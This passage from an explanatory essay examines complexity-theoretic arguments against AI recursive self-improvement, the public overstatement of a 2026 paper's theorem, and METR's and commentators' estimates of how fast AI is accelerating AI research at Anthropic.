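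One comment on the post imagines two programs that predict the path of a ball thrown on the Moon. The first stores a hundred data points and draws straight lines between them. The second calculates a parabola from the ball's starting position, its velocity and the Moon's gravity. If the measurements are half a second apart, the straight lines miss the true height by up to five centimetres, even if the measurements are perfect. If ten bits of each measurement are random error, the first program also stores about 1,000 bits of noise that the second does not need. With no further input, the first program could fit a parabola to its data and output the second program, which would be simpler and, if the measuring errors are small, more accurate.

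Some readers defended the thread by assuming that p1 is the shortest program that predicts as well as it does. A better predictor is then never shorter than p1, so the argument is nearly right. But it doesn't apply to a program that is longer than necessary, as real programs almost always are.

For example, suppose a program with a complexity of ten billion bits scores 70 on some test of prediction. If the shortest program that scores 70 is one billion bits long and the shortest that scores 95 is three billion, the non-increase bound does not rule out the ten-billion-bit program writing one that scores 95, because its complexity is already well above three billion bits.

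If a large program were the shortest that predicts as well as it does, nobody could prove it. Suppose a formal system proved that no program shorter than p, which has a billion bits, predicts as well as p. Any description of p's text can be turned into a program, slightly longer than the description, that prints the text and runs it, and so predicts just as well. The system could therefore also prove that the complexity of p's text is close to a billion bits or more. By Chaitin's theorem, a sound system cannot prove that a text's complexity is above a certain limit, which depends on the system.

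A commenter saw no reason why even the shortest program could not do what we would ordinarily call recursive self-improvement before making its prediction, by writing better and better programs and using the last one to answer. An observer would see these successors only by watching the program run, since the final prediction would not reveal them.

### Evolution and learning children

Other commenters objected that the argument proves too much, because it would also rule out evolution and learning in children, who become better at predicting the world as they grow up.

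The non-increase bound does not apply to a child, because a child sees and hears. For the same reason, it does not apply to a computer program with a camera or an internet connection. An argument that covered programs that observe the world would also cover children, and would be wrong. The argument is right about the complexity of programs that receive no input, but most of the systems that people expect to improve themselves are not of that kind. Evolution also receives outside information, since random mutations and the environment both supply bits that the genome did not contain.

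Two further comments concern what counts as part of a program. The first is that an interpreter has fixed complexity but can run programs of any complexity, because it receives them as data. The second is that any capable system can leave part of its thinking to outside devices. If a program consults Wikipedia, either its code must include Wikipedia and everyone who might edit a page just before the program reads it, or its Kolmogorov complexity does not measure what it can do.

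### "Mathematically proved"

The idea reached a much wider audience in 2026 through the first version of Zenil and colleagues' paper on self-training, posted in January as *On the Limits of Self-Improving in Large Language Models* (Zenil 2026). That version's theorem applied only if the share of outside data in training falls towards zero.

Blog and social media posts about the result left out the condition. A blog post of April 2026 was titled "AI Cannot Self Improve and Math behind PROVES IT!" The news aggregator PulseAugur collected posts that repeated the claim, including one that read "scientists have proved mathematically that AI cannot bootstrap itself into superintelligence". Its writer added that anyone familiar with the second law of thermodynamics already knew this. This comparison has the same weakness as Yampolskiy's comparison with a perpetual motion machine, because the second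 law limits systems that exchange no energy with their surroundings, and a data centre may draw hundreds of megawatts.

An essay published by Web Directions uses this paper as the first of three examples of a pattern in which a paper proves that a formal object has a limitation under certain assumptions, and a blogger or journalist then drops the assumptions and announces that researchers have proved AI cannot do something. The headlines about this paper left out two assumptions. One was that the share of outside data shrinks. The other was in the paper's subtitle, which left room for systems that combine language models with a search for explicit programs. The original theorem was itself too strong, according to the paper's later revision.

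### Improvement with people in charge

In a July 2026 survey, Chen and colleagues describe more carefully what the formal limits cover. Only 60 of the papers they review deal with the theory, limits and safety of self-improvement. They sort the attempts to limit self-improvement into four kinds.

The first kind, like Lu's theorem, concerns what self-revision can compute in principle. The second describes growth as a dynamical system and looks for physical and informational conditions that rule out runaway growth. The third is economic. Whitfill and Wu used data on four leading laboratories from 2014 to 2024 to estimate whether research labour can replace computing power. In one of their models it can, which would allow an intelligence explosion through better software alone. In the other, which accounts for the size of the largest training runs, more of either is of little use without more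 of the other. The fourth kind is Zenil's theorem, which the survey describes in its strong January form.

In a paper on what he calls Socratic learning, Tom Schaul argued that an agent in a closed system can master any capability if its feedback is informative and points towards the right goal, its experience is broad enough, and it has enough capacity. He does not require information from outside the system. Success depends mainly on the feedback, as it does in the experiments with proof checkers and Python programs.

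Chen and colleagues say in their survey that the sceptics' case includes the strongest formal results in the field, but that none of these results limits what bounded self-improvement can achieve when people choose its direction. They refer to an essay by the AI company Anthropic that describes three possible futures, in which progress stalls, AI makes research steadily more efficient while people set the goals, or AI takes over the whole process. They hold that the second is compatible with every impossibility theorem they surveyed, and that it arguably describes what the leading laboratories already do.

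Two of their examples show how far such systems have gone. AlphaEvolve, a coding agent from Google, found faster routines for multiplying matrices, better schedules for data centres and simpler circuits for Google's AI chips, all of which help to build later AI systems. Another system, A-Evolve-Training, ran the later stages of training for a model with 30 billion parameters over several weeks without human help. It scored 0.86 on a public leaderboard, against 0.87 for the best human entry, and came eighth out of about 4,000. During the run, it detected that its internal measure of progress was reaching record highs while the external score stayed still, and it changed its search. The system still had external input, since people had set the objective and the range of options, and the external score exposed the fault in its internal measure.

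Industry claims were bolder by then. In *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (August 2026), Axios quoted OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as saying "We are now, like, in the singularity". Axios also noted that people still select the research goals and that the industry had not reached full recursive self-improvement. Yang, a researcher about to join OpenAI, made the same judgment in Der Spiegel (2026), reasoning that people still decide which part of the code an AI should improve and that AI is not good enough at evaluating its own results.

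### METR's measurement

The best public evidence on how much AI speeds up AI research comes from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. Its staff spent 11 weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, interviewing about 15 employees and examining internal data. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025.

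The figure rests largely on an index that combines scores from many benchmarks. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Models therefore made about as much progress in one year as they had previously made in two. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that other ways of analysing the benchmarks gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including other companies' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI, and was confident that faster growth in computing power for training was not the cause.

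METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own, though researchers saw early signs that it soon might. It also found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the acceleration from growing over the next year. Outsiders cannot check METR's conclusions because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The benchmarks also consist largely of tasks with clear answers, where automatic feedback works best. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz infers that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away, but notes that Anthropic had redacted the analysis of bottlenecks.

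A doubling of overall progress implies a much larger speed-up of researchers' work. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, explains why in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). If better algorithms and more computing power for training contributed equally to past progress, and only algorithms speed up, algorithmic progress has to triple for the total to double. If algorithmic progress depends equally on labour and experiments, and the computing power for experiments does not change, it grows with the square root of labour, so tripling it takes nine times as much labour. Allowing for uncertainty, Cotra puts the range at about four to nine times, and nearer ten now that the easier discoveries are gone. Anthropic's staff informally reported a speed-up of about 12 times.

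The weak point in this estimate is the computing power for experiments. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong reason to give them more computers to test their ideas on. In the model he uses, software progress is proportional to

labour^0.55 × (computing power for research)^0.45.

Tripling progress takes about 7.4 times as much labour if only labour grows, but three times as much if the company triples both inputs. Counting this growth, Tadepalli estimates that AI accounts for less than half of the acceleration. His estimate relies on what the company had an incentive to do because the relevant internal figures are not public.

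Neither view is relevant to the theorems. The non-increase bound applies to a program without outside input, while Anthropic's research takes in new data, staff decisions and user reactions. The bound would not have explained a stall in Anthropic's progress. The acceleration does not contradict the bound either, because no one knows the Kolmogorov complexity of any of the models.

The dispute between Cotra and Tadepalli is about quantities the bound leaves out. An experiment that trains a small model to test a new algorithm can occupy thousands of processors for several days, yet its result adds almost nothing to the Kolmogorov complexity of a program that already contains the code, the data and the random seed.
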